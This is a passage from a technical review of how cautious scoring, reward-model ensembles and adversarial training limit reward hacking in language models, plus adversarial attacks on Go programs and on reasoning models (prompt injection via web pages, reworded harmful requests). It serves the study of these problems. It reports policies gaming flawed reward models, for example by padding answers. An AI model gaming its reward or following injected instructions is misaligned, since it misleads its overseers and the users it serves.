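$$\Big(1 + (\alpha - 1)\,\frac{\hat r}{\lambda}\Big)^{1/(\alpha - 1)}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, an answer that scores 1 is about 148 times as likely as one that scores 0.5 when $\alpha$ is close to 1, but only 1.8 times as likely when $\alpha = 2$.

Hsu and colleagues tested pools of up to 1,024 answers on maths, multiple-choice questions and general instructions. As the pool grew, the true reward from best-of-N eventually fell and the reward from Huang and colleagues' method levelled off early, while Hsu and colleagues' adaptive method reached a higher true reward without declining. However, Hsu and colleagues' formula for the Huang method omits the cut-off $\lambda$ that lets it reject low-scoring answers. If the tests used that formula, they compared the adaptive method with a weaker version of the Huang method.

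They acknowledge that the estimate is noisy with fewer than 50 answers and can be wrong when the scores form several clusters. The shape of the score distribution also can't show whether the high scores are deserved. Many answers may score near the maximum because the question is easy or because the reward model tends to overrate answers to that kind of question.

### Answers and actions

All these rules have to return one of the answers. The novelty penalty compares answers to the same question, so if a new domain makes them all look equally novel, the penalty doesn't change their ranking and the reward model's scores alone determine the choice. A designer could add a threshold above which the system declines to answer or refers the question to a person, but these tests, like those on robots and video games, would have counted that as a failure.

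A wrong answer to a maths problem doesn't affect the next problem, but if an agent managing a server deletes the backups, it has to make every later choice without them. Accuracy counts a harmless mistake and a ruinous command equally, so a method could improve accuracy while making the worst outcomes more common.

Tuning was also easy in these experiments because the researchers had the correct answers and could try many values of $N$, $\beta$ or $\lambda$. When an agent signs a contract or changes a patient's treatment, the true result may take months to appear, and the designer has to decide how cautious the agent should be before then.

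## Experiments that apply caution at different stages

The same reward model can choose among a language model's finished answers and train the language model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Over thousands of these steps, the language model's answers move away from those the reward model learned from, so the optimisation causes a distribution shift. Designers can use the same cautious score during training or when choosing among finished answers, and two studies from 2023 did both.

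Fine-tuning usually includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model $\pi_0$. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}\Big],$$

where $r$ is the score of answer $a$ and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a common measure of how far the policy has moved.

### Three ways to combine reward models

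*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three rules for combining the scores of several reward models. Suppose five models score one answer at 4, 4, 4, 4 and −1, and all score another at 2.

| Rule | Formula | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\bar r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i$ | 3 | 2 |
| Minimum | $\min_i r_i$ | −1 | 2 |
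| Mean minus variance penalty, $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\bar r - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2$ | 1 | 2 |

The mean selects the first answer, and the other two rules select the second. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the first answer would score 2.6 and win. The mean is not pessimistic, because a single model that greatly overrates an answer can raise that answer's average above the rest.

Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judgement. It labelled pairs of answers, and they trained five much smaller reward models on the labels. These started from the same pretrained model and differed only in their random seeds. In one version of the experiment, a quarter of the labels were made wrong to imitate disagreement among human annotators. A language model with 1.4 billion parameters then either generated up to 12,500 answers per question for best-of-N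 or was trained for 3,000 steps with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

For selection, a pessimistic score was enough to keep the true score from declining, even with 12,500 answers. This held for both the minimum and the variance penalty, but the true score did decline under the mean when labels were noisy. Compared with a single reward model, the ensembles improved the final true score by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones.

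In fine-tuning, the same two pessimistic rules reduced reward hacking without stopping it. Adding a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.01$ stopped it without noticeably lowering performance. With a single reward model, stopping it required $\beta = 0.2$, a penalty 20 times as strong, which lowered performance considerably.

Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the five reward models disagreed during fine-tuning. With noisy labels, the variance among their scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean score, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. The penalty kept the policy producing answers on which the reward models agreed.

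### Errors that every member shares

Agreement among reward models is useful only if they are not all wrong in the same way. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with human preferences and more varied ensembles. The researchers pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, then turned each one into five reward models for each task. An ensemble of five could therefore share one pretrained model or draw on five different ones.

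The reward models were similarly accurate on familiar answers. At the largest size, their accuracy at judging summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But two reward models with different pretraining chose different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time.

Ensembles selected better summaries when their members were pretrained separately. When the largest reward models chose summaries of Reddit posts, the chosen summary beat one from the starting model 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared pretraining, and 90% with one whose members were pretrained separately. These figures may be too favourable because the judge was a still larger reward model trained on the same data. The rule for combining scores made little difference, and the plain mean was usually the best or close to it.

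Fine-tuning moved the policy much further from its starting point, and in some runs the judge's score fell while the training score kept rising. This happened most with single reward models, often with ensembles that shared pretraining, and rarely with more varied ensembles. A second judge, a general language model not trained on the preference data, detected more of these declines.

The policy learned some bad habits even from the more varied ensembles. In the human data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected assistant answers contained lists, but after fine-tuning about half of the policy's answers did. Summaries doubled in length, although the ones people preferred had been only slightly longer than the ones they rejected. When the goal was factual accuracy, summaries became short and lost many of their numbers. All members of the ensemble rewarded these habits, so there was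 no disagreement to penalise. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where fine-tuning can take the policy.

Coste and colleagues' results may have been more favourable because their mislabelling was random. Every reward model can learn a slight human preference for longer summaries, but random errors contain no such pattern to learn.

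*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that as an ensemble grows to $n$ members, ideal fine-tuning on their mean approaches the result of fine-tuning on the average of all such reward models, with a gap that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. Independent errors therefore cancel out, but shared errors remain in an ensemble of any size, as when every member overrates lists by one point.

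Fine-tuning then magnifies the remaining scoring errors, because under a KL penalty the ideal policy weights answers exponentially by score. Overrating an answer by one point multiplies its probability relative to other answers by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 2.7 for $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 for $\beta = 0.1$.

### How much to subtract

Recent work replaces the reward model's single score with a probability distribution over possible scores. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, imagine an adversary who can shift this distribution towards low scores but pays for each shift. The resulting pessimistic score is

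$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

It approaches the mean when $\beta$ is very large and the minimum when $\beta$ is close to zero. If the scores follow a bell curve, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by $2\beta$, which is the variance penalty with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$. The table shows the results of both versions for the scores 4, 4, 4, 4 and −1.

| $\beta$ | Full formula | Variance penalty |
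|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.25 | −0.6 | −5.0 |

In the last row, the variance penalty gives a score well below every member's. Hahami and colleagues still recommend this penalty as the default for small ensembles, because finer details of the distribution are hard to estimate from a few scores. Even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71% with five members.

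They set $\beta$ equal to the strength of the KL penalty, so a policy with more freedom to move is scored more pessimistically. They acknowledge that the two settings need not match, and they report no experiments.

### The same distance penalty in training and in selection

A designer can also make the penalty on distance stricter. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent reward hacking. Their method, $\chi$PO, changes one line of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. DPO uses the logarithm of $z = \pi(a)/\pi_0(a)$, the factor by which training has changed an answer's probability. $\chi$PO uses $z + \log z$ instead, which adds a chi-squared penalty proportional to the average of $z$.

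When an answer becomes 100 times as likely, $z$ is 100 but $\log z$ is only 4.6. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal policy under a KL penalty can make an answer up to about 22,000 times as likely as before. Under the new penalty, the limit is about 11 times, ignoring constants.

The average of $z$ is also the coverage $C$, which limits a reward model's error on a policy's answers, so the chi-squared penalty grows with the possible error in the scores. With $n$ preference pairs, $\chi$PO's shortfall against any chosen policy is guaranteed to be at most proportional to $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $C$ is that policy's coverage. The proof assumes that the answers in the pairs came from the starting model.

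The selection method that Huang and colleagues published in 2025 applies the same chi-squared penalty by rejection sampling and leaves the language model unchanged. The designer can therefore change $\beta$ at any time, whereas changing it in $\chi$PO means training the model again. However, the selection method has to draw many answers to each question, while a model fine-tuned with $\chi$PO needs only one. The selection method's guarantee covers error from a flawed reward model that it takes as given, while $\chi$PO's covers error from having too few preference pairs.

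### Ensembles of policies

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, split the caution between training and deployment. Their method, PEPO, divides the preference data into parts and fine-tunes a separate policy on each. When a question arrives, PEPO gives each answer the lowest probability that any of the policies assigns to it, then rescales these probabilities to add up to one.

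| Answer | Probability under three policies | Average | Lowest, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.40, 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| C | 0.20, 0.30, 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

To sample from the last column, the system draws an answer from one policy and accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any of the three policies gives that answer, divided by the probability the chosen policy gives it. If the first policy produces an A, the system accepts it 2% of the time, but it always accepts a B. The more the policies disagree, the more draws the system needs. Barla and colleagues propose that a system could reply "I do not know" if it accepts nothing within a set number of attempts. This would let it decline unfamiliar questions, but it would not help if all the policies had learned the same mistake.

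The experiment compared PEPO with other methods by how often each method's answers beat the starting model's on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. The comparison uses the best result each method reached during training.

| Starting model | PEPO | $\chi$PO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 85.3% |

DPO's win rate rose for a few passes through the data and then fell sharply, while PEPO's stayed higher. The comparison put $\chi$PO at a disadvantage because the preference data contained answers from many other language models, which breaks an assumption of $\chi$PO's proof. In a toy problem with three actions, $\chi$PO did well when the starting policy matched the source of the data, but failed when the starting policy rarely took the best action, because it then treated that action's high value as unreliable.

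In another test, Barla and colleagues kept the trained policies fixed and varied only how the system combined them. Comparing whole answers, as described above, gave win rates of 72.7%, 68.1% and 69.1% after one, two and three passes through the data. A faster approximation that combines the policies one token (a word or part of a word) at a time gave 67.8%, 65.4% and 65.3%. This choice, made at deployment, therefore changed the win rate by about three to five percentage points. They used the faster version in their larger experiments, but their guarantee covers only the slower one, and only for finite lists of questions and answers.

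### A cautious start before further training

Designers sometimes fine-tune a model conservatively on fixed data and then continue training it against a reward model. The conservative first stage should keep the model close to answers that the reward model can judge. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter language model, using direct preference optimization (DPO) at three levels of conservatism ($\beta = 0.31$, 1.00 and 2.38). A higher $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point. They then trained each version further on school maths problems, using the mean score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models as the reward. These reward models had learned from preferences about general instructions. The researchers measured true performance by the share of correct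 final answers.

The measure of reward hacking adds up how far the reward models' score exceeds the accuracy over the course of training, after each is divided by its initial value.

| Conservatism in the first stage | Reward-hacking damage | Average disagreement among reward models |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 0.31$ | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| $\beta = 1.00$ | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| $\beta = 2.38$ | 145.8 | 2.09 |

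Sahoo and colleagues propose that conservative training makes a policy's answers less varied and confines them to a region where the reward models disagree, and that further training then exploits this disagreement. They recommend a moderate level of conservatism and estimate the best $\beta$ at about 1.08 by fitting a three-parameter curve to three points. They acknowledge that such a curve fits three points exactly by construction.

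The perfect rank correlation between conservatism and damage is also weak evidence. Three results can be ordered in six ways, so a steady increase would occur by chance one time in six, which is too often to support the reported $p < 0.05$.

Several of their own measurements also fit the explanation poorly. Entropy, which measures the variety of the policy's word choices, was almost the same at all three levels (0.81 to 0.82), and the most conservative policy's entropy rose during the second stage. That policy's answers were closer to the reward models' training data than the other two policies' answers were. The appendix is meant to prove that entropy falls as $\beta$ rises, but its calculation gives the opposite result.

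The damage measure itself may be flawed. For the least conservative policy, the difference between the two rescaled quantities fell as low as −3 million. This could happen if the policy's initial measured accuracy was zero, because the formula would then divide by about one ten-millionth, and a later accuracy of 36% would give a difference of about −3 million. The measure counts negative differences as no damage, so the least conservative policy may have scored well for this reason alone.

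The second stage also differed between the three policies, because the strength of its distance penalty depended on the same $\beta$. The experiment therefore did not vary the first stage alone, though this does not obviously explain the result, since a stronger penalty should reduce reward hacking. The training score also did not use the ensemble's disagreement, so the study did not test a pessimistic reward.

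In the second stage of training, Sahoo and colleagues measured distance from the policy the first stage produced. It therefore seems reasonable to conclude that each stage can move the policy further, and that a small step in the first stage does not limit the next one.

### Hardening the reward model

Adversarial training can also make the reward model itself harder to fool. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a language model to attack a reward model as follows:

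1. The attacker earns a high reward for answers that the target reward model scores above the average for ordinary answers and that a second reward model scores very low.
2. The designers keep the answers on which the two reward models disagree unusually strongly.
3. They pair about 1,000 of these with good ordinary answers, label the ordinary ones as preferred, and train a new reward model on the original data plus the new pairs.
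4. They repeat the attack on the new reward model. After two rounds the attack no longer succeeded.

The attack worked more than 80% of the time on three leading reward models, the largest with 340 billion parameters. They gave high scores to answers with no punctuation or with random text in the middle. With the hardened reward models, RLHF could run for three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared.

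Bukharin and colleagues compared their method with two ensemble rules, the mean and the mean minus the standard deviation. They also tested when disagreement within the ensemble indicates an answer's quality, as scored by a separate reward model. The correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.05 for ordinary answers and −0.70 for the attacker's answers. A penalty on disagreement may therefore add noise to much of fine-tuning and become useful only once the policy produces strange answers. Bukharin and colleagues instead use disagreement to find bad answers and turn them into training data.

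But their attacker looks only for answers that the second reward model scores low. If both models overrate lists, the attacker gets little reward for writing them, so the new training data will not correct the error. Training the reward model on the attacker's answers shares this weakness with ensembles, even though it applies the caution during the reward model's training.

### One choice or thousands of updates

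In an idealised calculation, it makes no difference whether pessimism enters during fine-tuning or afterwards. Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, subtract an uncertainty $\kappa(a)$ from each answer's reward. They show that the best policy for this pessimistic reward is the ordinary fine-tuned policy with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{-\kappa(a)/\beta}$ and then rescaled. A designer could apply this correction without further training. With $\beta = 0.1$, an uncertainty of 0.2 multiplies an answer's probability, relative to that of an answer with no uncertainty, by about 0.14.

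The experimental support is only modest. In a small grid world with twice the usual randomness, the pessimistic policy earned about 7% more than ordinary DPO and broke 73% fewer constraints. On a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, reweighting left accuracy at predicting human preferences unchanged at 58%.

In practice, fine-tuning and selection differ more than this calculation suggests, partly because they search different ranges of answers. If the starting model gives an answer one time in a billion, choosing the best of 12,500 samples returns it at most once in 80,000 questions. Fine-tuning can make it the usual answer, because each update builds on answers that earlier updates made more likely.

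Fine-tuning also raises the score less efficiently than best-of-N. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-N came close to the highest average score possible at each KL divergence, while PPO, DPO and a third training algorithm fell well short. To reach a given score, a fine-tuned policy therefore has to move further from its starting point, towards answers that the reward model may misjudge. The scores in this comparison came from a reward model, so they do not show that the answers were better.

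When a system selects once from a fixed pool of answers, penalising disagreement between reward models removes some doubtful answers. In fine-tuning, the policy keeps changing to earn a higher penalised score, so it can move toward answers that every reward model overrates, which carry no penalty. A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from its starting point whether or not the reward models agree, which may be why Coste and colleagues needed it for fine-tuning but not for selection.

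A mistake in selecting among sampled answers affects one answer, but a policy that has learned to pad its summaries will pad them for every user. Making the score more pessimistic afterwards has no effect until someone retrains the policy. Like other frozen policies, it also answers unfamiliar questions without any new check. Designers still have a strong practical reason to fine-tune, because selecting from many answers takes a lot of computation for each question. Coste and colleagues needed about 700 hours on a high-end graphics processor to generate and score 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 questions, or about 42 minutes per question.

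## Tests by attackers who adapt

Bukharin and colleagues' hardened reward models resisted new attacks of the kind used in their training. Outside the laboratory, an attacker can study the finished defence and try a different kind of attack. An adaptive attacker does this, tailoring the attack to the defence. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) defines an unforeseen adversary as one whose possible attacks include all those the defence's designer assumed in training, plus others, and an adaptive attacker searches for those others.

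An agent that mishandles one situation in a million will rarely meet that situation by chance, but an attacker who finds it can produce it every time. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, illustrate the difference by adding artificial snow to photographs. Random snowfall barely affected image classifiers, but even lighter snow made them confidently wrong when an optimiser chose the intensity and direction of the flakes.

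An attacker's success rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often a car would fail in its first real snow. But a successful attack proves that a weakness exists, even one that years of ordinary use have missed. Attackers are also limited in what they can change. A Go player can't change the rules of the game, so attacks on Go programs test how the programs handle unexpected behaviour by an opponent, but not how they handle unexpected dynamics.

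### A simple strategy against a superhuman program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest openly available Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search uses the network to look ahead. More search steps per move make KataGo stronger.

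Go should be a favourable case for robustness. The program always trains against an opponent, and it plays far better than any human.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker network to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. It learned only from its own moves, playing against gradually stronger versions of KataGo.

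The researchers' first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then added a rule against early passing, and the same attacker lost all 1,000 games. A new attacker, trained against the patched program, exploited a more serious weakness. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring.

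This attacker won 97% of games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above human level. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. It still loses to amateurs, so it wins by exploiting a blind spot in KataGo rather than by playing better Go. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records. Without computer help, the expert beat a top-ranked KataGo program in more than 90% of games, and won even after giving it a nine-stone head start.

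For most of a losing game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99%. It often fell only one move before KataGo lost the ring. A rule for requesting help when that estimate fell would therefore act too late.

Wang and colleagues did not test whether an ensemble would have detected the mistake. People have since used the same strategy to beat several separately trained programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, so the programs in an ensemble might all make the same mistake. But the original attacker, trained only against KataGo, won just 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, which is some evidence that they might not.

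### Three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new version, even when KataGo used only 32 search steps. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 steps.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. The last column of the table compares the computation used for the attacker with that used for the defender.

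| Defence | Attacker | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's share of defender's computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known positions, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Known positions, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Known positions, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Known positions, May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
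| Known positions, May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Final-round attacker | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Final-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% | Under 5% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% | Under 5% |
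| Different network architecture | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

Training on known positions stopped the known attack, but the "gift" attacker found a different trick. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions stops it from recapturing. The developer added positions from the December 2023 attacks to KataGo's training, but the next attacker succeeded with a larger ring. Human players can easily see how to defend against all these variations.

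For the second defence, the researchers ran nine rounds of training. In each round, they trained an attacker against the current defender, then trained the defender with 18% of its games against that attacker and the rest against itself. With a little search, each defender usually beat the attacker it had trained against and all the earlier ones. According to *Beyond the Board* (2024), a plain-language summary of the study, this robustness did not transfer to unseen attackers. The defence also weakened KataGo in ordinary play. The original version beat the hardened one in 66% of games when both used 4,096 search steps.

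The figure of under 5% understates how much computation the separately trained attacker took relative to the defence, because the defender's total of about 28,300 GPU-days includes about 21,700 for KataGo's original training. The nine rounds added about 6,600 GPU-days, and the new attacker took 1,401, or about a fifth of that. Within the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders. An adversary in minimax regret training would have to do a similar search.

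The third defence replaced the convolutional network that KataGo uses with a vision transformer. A convolutional network builds up its view of the board from local patterns, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this might make it misjudge large rings. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program Tseng and colleagues trained with one still lost 78% of games to a retrained attacker. It had far less training than KataGo, so the result is weak evidence of how hard it would be to attack a stronger program. But the original attacker, which had never played against a transformer, also won 2.5% of games at 512 steps.

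*ResTNet* (2024) reports that a mixture of the two designs significantly reduced the success of an existing ring attacker. As KataGo's history shows, this is weaker evidence of robustness than resistance to an attacker trained against the new design. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the vulnerability to ring attacks comes from self-play, because an opponent that chooses moves exactly as the program does is unlikely to try a strange ring.

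The same pattern appears outside Go. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that retraining made agents more robust, but this robustness collapsed against retrained attackers.

In July 2026 the top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one, with a two-stone head start and a limit of 20 seconds per move for KataGo, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). Shin won by sound, cautious play, so the match is evidence about KataGo's strength under those conditions, not about its blind spots. In August the former champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people can beat the best programs by deliberately playing foolish-looking moves, according to 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). His remark agrees with the earlier studies, though it was not a test.

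### What more search bought

More search helped the original KataGo only gradually. The ring attacker's win rate fell from 97% at 4,096 search steps per move to 82% at one million and 72% at ten million, though the last two figures come from only 50 games each. Ten million steps take more than an hour per move on a fast home computer.

Search helped hardened programs much more in some games. After the nine rounds, raising the search from 512 to 4,096 steps cut the separately trained attacker's win rate from 81% to 4%. But the final-round attacker still won 42% of games at 65,536 steps, and an opponent would choose the attacker that works best.

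Search adds deliberation without making a player pessimistic. Like worst-case planning, it considers the opponent's strong replies, but it judges the resulting positions with the same network and doesn't mark them down for being unlike those in training. If the network gives a doomed ring a 99% chance of being safe, more search helps only if it looks far enough ahead to reach the capture. A pessimistic player would avoid large rings because it had little experience of them, even before it could see how they might be captured. Neither Go study tested such a player.

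### Detecting an attack

Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detecting a manipulated input, so that an agent can abstain, is not much easier than responding to it correctly.

Let $x$ be an ordinary picture with the correct label $y$, and let $d$ measure the distance between two pictures. A detector $f$ is robust at distance $\epsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly and

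$$f(\hat x) \in \{y,\ \text{reject}\} \quad \text{whenever } d(x,\hat x) \le \epsilon.$$

A detector that is robust up to distance $\epsilon$ may refuse to label a picture altered by up to that distance, but it must never accept one with the wrong label. Tramèr shows that any such detector can be used to build a classifier that correctly labels every picture altered by up to $\epsilon/2$.

Suppose the detector is robust when no pixel changes by more than 8 brightness levels out of 255, and an attacker changes $x$ by up to 4 levels to get $\hat x$. The classifier works as follows:

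1. It runs the detector on $\hat x$. If the detector accepts the picture, the classifier uses its label.
2. If the detector rejects it, the classifier looks for any picture within 4 levels of $\hat x$ that the detector accepts, and uses that picture's label.

The search always succeeds, because the detector accepts the original picture, which is within 4 levels of $\hat x$. Any picture the search finds is at most 4 + 4 = 8 levels from the original. The detector never accepts a wrong label within that distance, so the classifier's answer is correct.

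Conversely, a classifier that is robust to changes of 4 levels can be turned into a detector that is robust to changes of 8, by making it reject any picture that has a differently labelled neighbour within 4 levels. The detector may reject more of the ordinary pictures, which can lower its accuracy when there is no attack.

The proof does not provide a usable classifier, because searching all nearby pictures is intractable for a neural network. A fast detector might therefore exist without an equally fast classifier. But the construction needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that data seems to limit robustness more than computation does, so a claim of strong detection should be as surprising as a claim of correct classification at half the distance.

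Tramèr used this comparison to check 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any then known. One detector's reported accuracy was 75% at a distance of 2.9, while the best classifier reached 30% at half that distance. The claims were this high mainly because most of the tests used fixed attacks instead of attacks adapted to the detector. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), an earlier review of ten detectors, had found that many failed even when the attacker did not know about them. Methods with mathematical guarantees fit Tramèr's theorem closely. One classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% for changes of up to 4 levels, and one detector had 37% for changes of up to 8.

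An agent that asks for help when unsure is a detector in this sense. If we ignore the computation required, an agent that reliably abstains under attack already has enough information to act correctly under attacks half as large, so the option to abstain at most doubles the size of the attack it can withstand. A designer therefore can't expect a help action to make up for a model that small changes easily fool.

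The theorem covers only worst-case changes to familiar inputs. It also requires a true distance metric, so it doesn't apply to the usual way of measuring a sticker placed over part of a picture. A picture of a boot falls outside the theorem because it is not a slightly altered digit and has no correct digit label. The theorem therefore gives no reason to doubt that an ensemble can detect ordinary clothing, as Mohammedalamen and colleagues' ensemble did. An attacker might still be able to alter the picture of the boot until the reward models agreed on "7".

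### Training on one attack and testing on others

Kang and colleagues measured how well adversarial training against one attack protects against others. They trained 48 image classifiers, each against a particular kind and size of alteration, and tested them on altered photographs. The table shows results for two kinds of training, one that limits the change to each pixel and one that limits the overall change to the picture. The six other attacks included warping, fog, snow and changes to the compressed image file. A score of 100 would match the accuracy of classifiers trained directly against that attack.

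| Training | Accuracy on unaltered photographs | Score against the training attack | Average score against six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | – | 14.0 |
| Pixel changes up to 4 levels | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| Pixel changes up to 16 levels | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| Pixel changes up to 32 levels | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| Limited overall change | 76.8% | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| Both kinds | 68.4% | 81.5 and 87.9 | 50.9 |

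Kang and colleagues conclude that current defences provide little robustness to unforeseen attacks, which seems too harsh for the best of them, since they raised the average score from 14.0 to 50.7. But stronger training against pixel changes eventually made classifiers less robust to other attacks, while their scores against pixel changes stayed high, so a designer who tested only with the training attack would have chosen the wrong classifier. Adding a second attack to training made almost no difference.

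Mixing simple random alterations into the training pictures, without an adversary, also helped a little. It raised another network's average score from 13.2 to 23.2. It also slightly raised accuracy on unaltered photographs, whereas adversarial training lowered it.

Transfer was better in a recent test on language models. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes a model trained in a game against another model that learned to write harmful requests. The researchers then tested it with three established attack methods that adapt to their target. The success rates of the two methods that write readable requests fell from 45.0% to 7.2% and from 48.8% to 10.0%. The success rate of the third, which does not have to produce readable text, fell from 61.6% to 25.3%. The defence was designed mainly for readable attacks, so it worked best on attacks that resembled its training.

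### Longer reasoning

Adversarial training requires the designer to know which changes an attacker can make. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tests a defence that does not require this knowledge, which is to let the model reason for longer before answering. The study used two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, with no adversarial training for the tasks tested.

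In one task, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage in which the attacker tried to make it give a wrong answer. In another, it had to answer a question using a web page that contained the attacker's instructions. As reasoning time grew, the attacks' success rate often fell towards zero. Sometimes it rose first, because the model needed a little reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions.

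Longer reasoning did not help much when the policy itself was unclear. Attackers reworded harmful requests until it was no longer clear that answering them broke a policy, and a model can reason carefully about such a request and still answer it.

Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview without knowing how long it was allowed to reason. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest reasoning setting, about 16 at the three middle settings and 22.6 at the highest. Each average is based on only 20 successful attacks. A determined attacker can easily make 23 attempts.

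Longer reasoning, like search in Go, makes better use of what a model has already learned but adds no penalty for uncertainty. It should therefore help less when an attack damages the model's understanding of its input. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 200 altered photographs on three related models that read both images and text.

| Adversarial training | Accuracy when answering directly | Accuracy after reasoning |
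|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| Light | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Extensive | 62.0% | 73.0% |

McDonald and colleagues count the first gain, with a p-value of 0.042, as not significant, but they used a strict threshold of 0.01. With so few pictures, the gains of 6.5, 9.5 and 11 percentage points are also too close together to show much by themselves.

A stronger attack gave clearer results. The attacker used full knowledge of the model's weights to adjust an image repeatedly, and the researchers counted the adjustments needed to succeed. They added computation simply by repeating a defensive instruction five times in the prompt. This raised the number of adjustments from 6.2 to 7.4 for the model without adversarial training, and from 25.4 to 63.2 for the model with the most. The extra computation at deployment therefore helped far more after robust training.

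*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that smaller, openly available models also became more robust when they reasoned for longer. But when the attacker had access to the intermediate reasoning, the models became less robust the longer they reasoned.

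## What deployed systems show

A deployed system meets conditions that nobody chose, so its record is more direct evidence about unanticipated shifts than a laboratory test or a planned attack. The record is also harder to interpret, because deployed systems usually combine caution from training with restraints added later, and there is no control group to separate their effects. A taxi company is unlikely to run half its cars without safeguards for comparison, whereas Queeney and colleagues could switch off the check on their simulated walking robot and see how much the score fell.

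Most of the detailed accounts also come from the companies themselves, which decide what to publish. A list of incidents doesn't give a failure rate unless someone also counts the times the system didn't fail. An incident, like a successful attack, therefore shows that a weakness exists but not how common it is.

### A power cut in San Francisco
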